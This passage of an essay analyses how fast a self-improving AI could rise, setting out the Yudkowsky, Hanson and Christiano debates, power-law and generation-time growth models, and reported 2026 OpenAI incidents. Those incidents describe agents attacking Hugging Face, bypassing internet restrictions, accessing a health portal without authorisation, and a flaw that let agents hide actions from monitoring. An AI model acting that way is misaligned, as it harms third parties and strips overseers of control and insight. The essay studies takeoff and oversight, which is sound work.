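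In the story, the humans need "a century or so" to solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, which is about a twentieth of a second on the aliens' clock. So most of the three days must go on waiting for the aliens, their laboratories and their postal service, and most of humanity spends the wait in cryonic suspension. Even if the humans had thought ten times faster, the takeover would have taken nearly as long.

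### How long people took in 2026

In three incidents at OpenAI in 2026, AI agents did something their developer had not intended, and people had to find out and react. None of the incidents was a FOOM, but they give real examples of how long people take to respond.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's investigation. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it still did not know who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An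 alert went off inside OpenAI on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the peak, and twelve from 8 July, to learn that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face reacted sooner, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

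OpenAI was much quicker to notice on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert after about fifteen minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and there was confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

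By 25 September, five days after the incident, OpenAI had announced a wider pause in training its most capable models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted eleven days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That figure counts from the day of the incident.

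The slowest response was to an incident on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident, according to Mediafax.

A large rise in ability would probably be easier to spot than one agent's visit to a website, because developers regularly test what their models can do. But monitoring has gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting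 its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this.

Laws usually take far longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties starting later. Governments can move faster when they agree there is an emergency. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction in March 2020, but by then the danger was obvious.

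The table compares these response times with the amount of thinking an AI could do if it really ran at 10,000 times human speed.

| If the rise takes | Thinking time at 10,000 times human speed | Human response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours | About 3 years | Staff stop one training run, if an alert has already reached them |
| Two weeks | About 380 years | A company traces an incident to its own AI, or pauses its training |
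| Three months | 2,500 years | A company finds an incident that it missed at the time and informs a government |
| Three years | 30,000 years | Lawmakers get most of the way through an ordinary law |

If FOOM took "weeks or hours", as Yudkowsky originally put it, a company might have time to act, but most legislatures would not. Even the two-year FOOM he was willing to accept would be over before a law on the AI Act's timetable came into force, so it could be effectively instantaneous for lawmakers who wait until the rise begins.

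### Preparing the response in advance

People can start preparing before AI begins improving rapidly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, anticipates that AI could compress decades of technological development into years or months. It recommends preparing some responses beforehand, designing institutions early and using AI tools to help people make decisions. For example, a company could agree in advance that a certain alert always stops a training run. It could then debate the rule without time pressure, and a computer could carry it out in seconds.

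This is a good reply, but the September incident shows how it can go wrong. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, people had to decide what to do, and the delay was about ten times as long as it had taken to raise the alert. OpenAI has since added two independent layers of controls, either of which should block the same kind of access. But a company can only write a rule for a danger it knows how to recognise, and it has to keep following the rule when stopping is expensive and the last three alarms were false.

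AI can also speed up the response. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to help end the July attack. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. Human security researchers might have needed much longer to find them all.

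But this kind of help mostly speeds up thinking. An AI might draft an emergency law in a minute, but legislators would still have to read it, trust it and vote on it. The help also depends on whether one AI pulls far ahead of the others. If all the leading AIs improve together, the people defending against one of them can use the others. In the FOOM that Yudkowsky described, one system does pull far ahead, and the defenders have to rely on weaker AIs or trust the system they are trying to control. Preparation and AI assistance could make a takeoff lasting months much easier to manage. Against a single system that needed only hours, people would have little besides automatic controls that were already working.

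### Does the danger depend on speed?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI would not have to improve rapidly to overtake people. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses AIs building smarter AIs in a feedback loop, and *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of its supplement, calls it "decently likely" that an AI will work out how to improve itself and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed. But the supplement says that the book's argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans. By that argument, an AI that took twenty years to overtake humanity would be as deadly as one that took a week.

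This position goes further than Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, which allowed for a rise over two years. Proving that a FOOM in weeks is impossible would therefore not refute the book's main claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares think speed affects when people need to act. They compare AI progress to bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the dish within hours. They argue in the supplement that if people wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything, there may be very little time left to act.

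The bacteria example shows how steady growth can catch people out, but its urgency comes from the one-hour doubling time. If the dish is full after 48 hours, the colony covers less than one per cent of it at hour 41, seven doublings earlier. If each doubling took four months instead, those seven doublings would take more than two years, which would give people time to respond, though they might waste it.

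For this reason, the supplement's claim that "takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome" seems too strong. Speed may play no part in the argument about what a superhuman AI would do, but the chance of anyone building a dangerous one depends partly on what people do beforehand. A slow rise gives them more chances to learn from the failures of weaker systems, improve their safety methods and pass laws. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people will ignore the warnings, or that methods which work on weaker AIs will fail on stronger ones. They may be right, but these claims about politics and AI safety need their own evidence. Anyone who thinks people could use ten extra years well has a strong reason to care whether the rise takes a week or a decade.

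## Why do critics expect a slower rise?

The best-known critics of FOOM still expect AI to change the world enormously. Robin Hanson mainly disputes that one AI will leave everybody else behind, while Paul Christiano mainly disputes that such change could come without years of obvious warning. Both argue from how earlier technologies developed, as does the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that self-improvement would keep speeding up for long.

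### Tools that improve tools

If tool A helps people improve tool B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A, then improving any one of them eventually helps people improve it again. In a post from the 2008 debate, which he and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson wrote that such a group of tools can improve very quickly for a while, but that these "storms" of mutual improvement usually run out. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

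Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, tells investors that it has found an exceptionally good set of such tools. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then asked why anyone who laughs at UberTool should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

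Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would have to do something on the scale of the invention of brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a standard. So neither man thought an ordinary company could do it. They disagreed about whether a self-improving AI is more like a company or the first brains.

Hanson thought the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to running a real UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he then led a skilled team on this for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text used on the web. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Their tools had not made them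 radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas, and he doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky blamed the failure on weak "recursivity", by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He later titled a post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but doesn't improve the user's thinking. If new tools make a fifth of an engineer's work ten times faster, a 100-hour job still takes 82 hours, because the 80 hours spent thinking don't get any shorter.

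This explains well why Engelbart didn't take over the world, but it's a weaker answer to the point about small insights, which an AI would need too. An AI might produce thousands of them in a day if it could get them by thinking, but it would have to wait if it could get them only by seeing what goes wrong when millions of people use a product.

### Fast growth, but everywhere

Hanson's figures from economic history point to much faster change than *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting. In its account, he expects a gradual revolution, like those of farming and industry, in which many people build on one another's inventions over decades. But in 2008 he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, about every thousand years under farming, and about every fifteen years under industry. Growth therefore sped up roughly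 250-fold and then roughly 65-fold. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

Even if world output doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, so this part of Hanson's case does not count against a fast rise. His point was that the earlier jumps in growth spread beyond those who started them. The first farmers and industrialists did well, but they ended up sharing the new economy with many others.

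Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that whoever reaches an intelligence explosion first will quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs, and Hanson argued against it. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Whoever found the first one would have an advantage if the insights were few and huge, but not if they were many and small.

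Yudkowsky responded to the historical pattern with different examples. In 2008 he asked Hanson what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier occasions when something had taken over the world, and said he didn't mean farming or industry. His other posts suggest he meant the first living things and the human brain. Hanson accepted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. He thought farming and industry had led to more equal outcomes mainly because information leaked more by then, which he found encouraging.

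There are only four or five cases, and each man can choose the ones that support his view, so they are weak evidence about the next one.

### Could one project stay ahead?

Hanson's more useful contribution was a list of factors that widen or narrow the winner's lead in a competition. Leaks, shared standards and buying parts from one another keep competitors close together. A competitor can pull away if early wins make later ones easier, if quality depends on a few design choices, or if something valuable is easy to grab and defend.

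Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own. AIs with very different designs would find it harder to copy one another. Projects with different goals for the future would share less than Engelbart did, since he had little reason to hide the computer mouse from other scientists. An AI that took over the internet's badly defended computers could then defend them against the next AI. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

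In his 2014 post "I Still Don't Get Foom", Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people. But he couldn't accept that one project, using a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go within weeks from losing to a single person with ordinary tools to taking over the world. He saw intelligence as an average over a very large number of tasks. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had not seen one reasonable choice of overall design do hugely better than another, and he thought getting many details right mattered much more. In his view, a small project would have to become better at hundreds of separate kinds of learning.

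Yudkowsky replied, most fully in 2021, that one general ability can cover a huge number of tasks. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains could also build nuclear power plants, without evolving a separate talent for metallurgy.

That shows that broad ability is possible, but not that it is easy to acquire. People accumulated knowledge for thousands of years before they could build a power plant, and a young engineer spends two decades learning a small part of it. If an AI had to gather most of its knowledge from the world, its rise would be slower. It would probably also be less concentrated in one project, because rivals can buy or copy knowledge.

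But copying helps rivals less the faster the leader improves. Suppose rivals always take six months to copy the leader's latest improvements. If the leader's AI doubles in ability every three months, it is two doublings ahead, or four times as capable as theirs. If it doubles every week, it is 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable. Hanson's points about leaks and trade are about locality rather than speed, and they are convincing only if the rise is slow enough for the leaks to matter.

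### First good, then great

In his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano expected that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving itself, someone will have one that is mediocre at it. He expected people to use the mediocre one because it helps, and each breakthrough in AI research to need a little less human work than the last. By the time the research needs no human work, he argued, people will have been contributing so little that removing them makes hardly any difference.

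Yudkowsky accepted that a mediocre AI would come before a great one, but asked how long before. People went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building simple AI systems in about ten thousand years, a very short time in evolutionary terms. He suggested by analogy that the mediocre AI might arrive a month or an hour before the great one. He also repeated his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction.

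In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano framed his argument in terms of how long a given AI would need to FOOM on its own. An AI that needs two hours will come after one that needs two years, and Yudkowsky agreed with this. They disagreed about whether the faster AI will come more than two years later. If it does, the slower AI will have finished its FOOM before the two-hour one can start.

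Christiano guessed that the time needed would halve about once a year. Suppose that people keep starting new self-improving AIs and leave each one running. One that needs four years starts today, and finishes in four years. One that starts a year from now needs two years, and finishes after three. One that starts three years from now needs only six months, but finishes after three and a half. The earliest finisher starts about a year and a half from now and takes 17 months. More generally, if the time needed halves every *h* years and the first AIs are slow, the winner takes

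*h* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*h*

For the winner to take one week, the time needed would have to halve about every five days.

This is probably the best argument against "weeks or hours", because it holds even if improvement is easy, as long as AIs become good at improving themselves more gradually than that. It assumes that somebody would start AIs that improve themselves slowly, and Christiano admitted that nobody would bother with one that was uselessly slow. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then one day changed their minds.

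Yudkowsky rejected the smooth curve. He thought an AI below some threshold would never FOOM, however long it ran. Neither he nor Christiano expected GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to FOOM even with a billion times as long to think. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who joined the conversation, suggested that both men expected the time needed to fall from infinity to some finite number. Yudkowsky thought the first finite number would be small, and Christiano thought it would be large. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

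Neither of them had a measurement of that number. *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, a later defence of fast takeoff, argues that a smooth rise needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove. A gradualist can say of any one ingredient that something else will set the pace, but can't say this of every ingredient. That's right, so Christiano's case depends on naming the bottleneck. Yudkowsky likewise has to say what the missing ingredient is and why it would arrive all at once.

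### "Slow" by whose standards?

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before there is any one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 per cent. AI Impacts compares Christiano's measure with the scale used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A rise over a few years, which Christiano calls slow, would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

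In 2021 Christiano also described the fastest takeoff he found plausible. AI output doubles every year until AIs take over the research, then doubles in six months, then in three, and so on. All the later doublings would fit into a single year, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series. Christiano thought this unlikely but coherent. He put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about one in three.

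Yudkowsky thought the four-year doubling would never come. He expected governments to keep weaker AIs out of most of the economy, so world output would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until a superhuman AI abruptly killed everyone. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and then have to wait for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds very little to output. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, chips and mining equipment face fewer such barriers, and that it would be odd for every country to refuse them.

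Whoever is right about regulation, Christiano's definition doesn't measure how fast or how local the final rise would be. If AI improved smoothly for ten years while the law kept it out of hospitals and building sites, the result would count as fast. It would count as slow if millions of useful robots doubled the economy in four years and one laboratory's AI then went through a FOOM in a week. The definition does measure how much economic warning there would be, which matters a great deal for policy.

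### Bombs, aeroplanes and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky thought many technologies had worked only once somebody put all the pieces together. Nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. The atomic bomb had no slightly worse predecessor. He expected the decisive AI to be an odd prototype like these, built outside the areas that were getting most of the money.

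Christiano replied that such prototypes usually start out unimportant. People had to improve the Wrights' aeroplane a great deal before it mattered economically or militarily. He treated nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI, and even they took years and tens of billions of today's dollars, in a country that already spent far more on weapons than any other. He conceded that DeepMind's Go-playing programs had ended up perhaps ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but hardly anyone had spent much money on Go before DeepMind. Once companies are spending hundreds of billions on AI, he argued, they will have found most of the large, inexpensive improvements. He argued similarly about chimpanzees and humans that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability, so it could miss an easy improvement that an AI company would find.

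The atomic bomb shows that what a technology can do may jump suddenly, but not that the technology can be developed quickly, since thousands of people worked on the bomb for years. Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" still depends on the AI doing most of the development itself.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, to grow fairly smoothly, and Yudkowsky was willing to consider betting on jumps. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused this, it would look like Christiano's forecast coming true, although his own view didn't rule it out. As Christiano complained, Yudkowsky's view was compatible with almost anything until the end, when nobody could collect on a bet. Months later they settled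 on a bet about whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. It's hard to see how the result could be much evidence for or against a week-long FOOM.

### When ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

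Thorstad relies on this finding in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that self-improvement would have to speed up over many rounds to produce anything like Good's intelligence explosion, but each round uses up some of the easier ideas. He adds that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, that physical resources run out, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance. That last point depends on how performance is measured. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

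Thorstad's objections concern how fast and how far AI would rise. They do little to weaken the case for locality, since hard problems could slow the leader's rivals as much as the leader.

The usual reply to this kind of evidence, which Yudkowsky also gives, is that the researchers weren't getting smarter. The chip industry hired more people, with the same brains as before. Their computers improved every year, so the figures already include a little of the feedback, but people still did most of the thinking.

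The research needed to double chip density rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose, as Yudkowsky did in 1996, that the researchers are programs whose speed doubles each time chip density does. Each doubling then needs 15 per cent more work, but the programs do it twice as fast, so it takes about 57 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes two years, all the rest fit into less than three more. If only thinking takes time, ideas get harder to find far too slowly to stop the loop.

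The same calculation for the whole economy gives the opposite result. At 2 per cent growth, income per person doubles in about 35 years, and over that time the research needed to keep it growing rises about sixfold. If researchers only doubled in speed with each doubling of income, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last. Falling research productivity is therefore a serious objection to FOOM if improving AI is like improving the economy as a whole, but a fairly minor one if it is like improving chips.

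## What kind of growth would finish in days?

How long a self-improving AI's growth would take depends mostly on whether each doubling of its ability comes sooner than the last, and by how much. Doublings would speed up if AI research gets harder at the rate chip research has, and slow down if it gets harder at the rate economy-wide research has. One equation covers both cases and those in between, which makes it possible to check Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would almost certainly either stall or run away.

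### The power-law equation

The equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's ability, and dA/dt is how fast that ability is rising. The constant k sets the starting speed, and the exponent r determines how much progress speeds up as the AI improves. Each doubling of ability multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r.

If r is exactly 1, twice the ability gives twice the speed. The percentage growth rate never changes, so ability grows exponentially, like the savings of a bondholder who reinvests the interest. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. An r of ½ makes ability grow roughly with the square of the time, and an r of 0 gives a straight line. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and ability passes every finite level before a fixed date. For an AI that starts at A = 1, that date is

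t* = 1 / (k(r − 1))

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is 93 per cent as long at r = 1.1 and half as long at r = 2. If AI research gets harder the way chip research has, r is about 1.8. If it gets harder the way research across the economy has, r is about −0.6.

The equation can be useful even if the quantity it describes never reaches infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population in 1960. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It fitted most of that history quite well, but then population growth slowed. A model of AI progress could likewise be accurate over a millionfold rise and still be wrong about what comes after.

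### Testing the keyhole

Suppose an AI starts at A = 1 and at first improves at a rate that would double its ability every two years. That makes k equal to 0.347 a year. The time it takes to go from 1,000 times its starting ability to 1,000,000 times is then

(1,000^(1−r) − 1,000,000^(1−r)) / (k(r − 1))

for any r other than 1. The numbers below illustrate the equation and aren't a forecast.

| r | From 1 to 1,000 | From 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Reaches infinity after |
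|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 177 years | About 5,600 years | Never |
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 14 years | 7 years | 29 years |
| 1.5 | 5.6 years | 65 days | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 1 day | 2.9 years |

Yudkowsky thought that only an "exactly right" law of diminishing returns would let an AI improve at a pace people find comfortable. In this model, a fairly wide range of laws would allow such a pace. The second thousandfold increase takes about a century at r = 0.85 and about a month at r = 1.6. At r = 1.1, growth is technically runaway and reaches infinity in less than thirty years, but the second thousandfold increase still takes seven years, while a FOOM would finish it in days.

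Increasing returns therefore produce a thousandfold increase within hours only if they are strong or the AI is improving quickly when the process begins. If its initial rate would double its ability every four months instead of every two years, all the times in the table become six times shorter. The second thousandfold increase then takes fourteen months at r = 1.1, eleven days at r = 1.5 and about four hours at r = 2.

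Yudkowsky could answer that r won't stay constant, since he expected jumps and never thought an equation like this could describe a real takeoff. That is a fair reply, but he would then need another reason to call the keyhole narrow. Whether 0.85 to 1.6 is narrow depends on which values of r are likely, and he never gave a likely range.

The r = 2 row also shows how a sudden rise can follow a slow one. The first tenfold gain takes 31 months, the second 95 days, the third nine and a half days, and the fourth less than a day. Someone watching from the start would see almost three years of growth, with most of the visible change at the very end.

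### Where a value above 1 could come from

Most recent models of AI research borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who wrote down an equation for the growth of ideas in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, allowing for duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, growth is slower than exponential.

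Now replace the researchers with AIs, and let A be how efficiently an AI uses its chips. An AI that needs half as much computing power can run twice as many copies on the same machines. The number of researchers therefore rises in step with A, and the equation turns back into dA/dt = kA^r with

r = 1 + λ − β

So growth runs away if extra researchers help more than the growing difficulty hurts.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with central estimates from earlier work, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of 1.39. If efficiency starts out doubling every four and a half months, the equation has it becoming infinite after 16.65 months. Near the end, it goes from a thousandfold improvement to a millionfold improvement in about 32 days. That is alarmingly fast, but it's still a month rather than hours, even though the calculation assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately.

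The result also depends heavily on λ. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because two researchers working at the same time get at most twice as much done as one. Setting λ to 1 and leaving β alone lowers r to 0.99, which makes growth slightly slower than exponential, so there is no explosion. This is only a crude check, because β should be re-estimated when λ changes. But people who study research productivity disagree about these estimates by more than enough to change the result from "explosion next year" to "no explosion."

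### Faster than exponential, with no end date

With a power law, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on some date. This is a quirk of power laws. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that other equations accelerate forever without reaching infinity. The simplest is

dA/dt = kA log(A)

An AI with double-exponential growth might square its ability every two years. Starting from 2, it would reach 4 after two years, then 16, 256, 65,536, and about 4.3 billion after ten years. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but ability remains finite at every date. It would take two years to go from a thousand to a million, and another two to reach a trillion.

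Ord gives a plausible way for this to happen. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log(A) because they have more colleagues to learn from as A grows. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log(A). He concedes that this is still a narrow possibility, and that a little duplicated effort could easily prevent it. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction between growth that reaches infinity on a particular date and growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

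The distinction matters for reading real data. Say an AI's ability grows 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continues, ability is about 310 times its starting level after a year, and it never becomes infinite. A forecaster who considered only power laws would wrongly conclude that it would become infinite by a finite date.

### Improvement comes in rounds

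All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI got slightly better every instant and used the gain in the next. Real improvement comes in steps. A person or an AI has an idea, tests it, builds it into a system, and only then gets help from the better system. Ord compares this to the squeal of feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If they are thirty metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter, but the steps in AI improvement might last months or years.

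He borrows the term "generation time" for how long one trip round the loop takes. The loop might be one AI repeatedly adjusting its own weights, so the generations needn't be separate AIs.

If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, an AI's ability can't become infinite in a finite time, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount. For example, an AI that adds the square of its ability each round would go from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With six-month rounds, it would pass three million after two and a half years and keep growing, but its ability would always be finite. If the same rule applied continuously, its ability would become infinite after a finite time.

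That example should worry people as much as it reassures them, because growth that never becomes infinite can still make a huge leap between one version and the next. The last jump, from 1,806 to over three million, happens in a single round. By then the doubling time is about 17 days and falling quickly, even though each generation still takes six months.

Infinity becomes possible again if rounds get shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let T_n be the time the nth round takes and ΔA_n the ability it adds. Then ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if,

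T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … adds up to a finite total, and

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without limit.

If infinitely many rounds of self-improvement take a finite total time, and their total gain has no limit, ability passes every level by some date. If the total time is infinite, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. If the total gain is finite, ability has a ceiling.

Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. Suppose the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on. The rounds shrink towards nothing, but a thousand of them take seven and a half months, a million take over fourteen, and the total grows without limit. So even if ability grew enormously in every round, it would not become infinite by any date.

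If the rounds shrink very slightly faster, so that the nth takes 1/n^1.01 months, all of them together take about 100 months, or a little over eight years. An AI that added one unit of ability in the first round, half a unit in the second, a third of a unit in the third, and so on would reach infinite ability by then, even though its gains kept getting smaller. In Ord's model, then, ability becomes infinite in a finite time mainly because the rounds get shorter, and hardly at all because each one becomes more productive.

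### The Solomonoff series

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published the standard example of shrinking rounds in 1985, before Yudkowsky's 1996 version. Ord retells it as the same series of computer doublings, which take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. The total time is finite and ability doubles every round, so both conditions of the theorem hold.

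Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from something slightly different, the number of machine researchers that money could buy. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in total capacity, it would halve every two. Buying more machines would then speed up research, which would make machines cheaper, which would buy more machines. He wrote this as

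dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

where c is the size of the computer science community (people and machines together, set to 1 at the start), x is how much computing a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending. The constant a (he wrote A) fits the four-year halving.

With R = 1, a year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community. The equations then reach infinity after roughly four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget by 99 per cent makes the process less than five times as long, so in this model even a modest programme reaches infinity within decades.

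Solomonoff did not expect an actual infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and he was particularly unsure that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same percentage rate. He thought it very likely that the research community would become a hundred times as large within about 11 years. He compared the effect to people receiving relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, space rockets and computers in a single year. That would be a huge acceleration, but it would be spread over years rather than days.

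Yudkowsky was also more careful with the series than its reputation suggests. In 2001 he called the 1996 version "a metaphor, not a projection", and said it would start only after the AIs doing the research had reached human level. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) works through the series again with doublings that take 18 months, then nine months, and so on. In this version the engineers, the factories' customers and everyone else run on the chips the factories make, and computing power becomes infinite at a finite date. Yudkowsky then says that the scenario is not "the tiniest bit realistic" and that infinite computation in finite time is impossible under any physics we know.

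To get the halving, he had to assume that robots sped up along with the chips, so that building and experimenting kept pace with thinking. Under that assumption, if chip technology got stuck for ten years of research and the researchers were running 64 times as fast as people, the outside world would wait about eight weeks. But he noted that if the robots didn't speed up, you would have to use the growth curve for robots instead. In that case, the rounds stop shrinking well before they get close to zero.

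### How much difference a floor makes

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, so in another made-up example they shrink only until they reach a floor. Each round doubles an AI's ability. The first takes 180 days, and each later one takes half as long as the one before until it reaches the floor. Twenty rounds multiply ability by about a million. The table shows the first ten and the last ten separately.

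| Shortest possible round | First thousandfold | Second thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 360 days | 8 hours |
| One hour | 360 days | 14 hours |
| One day | 361 days | 10 days |
| One week | 384 days | 70 days |
| 30 days | 525 days | 300 days |

The first thousandfold increase takes between one and one and a half years whatever the floor is, but the second takes anything from an afternoon to most of a year, depending on the floor. Removing a one-hour floor saves about six hours, even though this is the difference between finite and infinite growth in Ord's theorem. Raising the floor from an hour to a week adds more than two months. Whether people could react therefore depends much more on the length of the floor than on whether growth ever becomes infinite.

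The second thousandfold increase would fit into one day only if its ten rounds averaged 2.4 hours each, including the time to find an improvement, check that it works, and get the better AI running.

Bigger gains per round would shorten the total time. A thousandfold gain in ability takes 73 rounds if each adds 10 per cent, ten if each doubles ability, and three if each multiplies it by ten. If a round takes at least a week, those totals are at least almost a year and a half, ten weeks and three weeks. A one-week minimum is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's "weeks" if an AI can repeatedly find tenfold improvements. It is compatible with "hours" only if most of the gain comes in a single jump.

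Some self-improvement loops are much shorter than others. An AI might redesign its scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds. Developing a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord argues that the shortest loops don't show that a FOOM could happen in seconds, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold might improve a bit, but it would very probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same.

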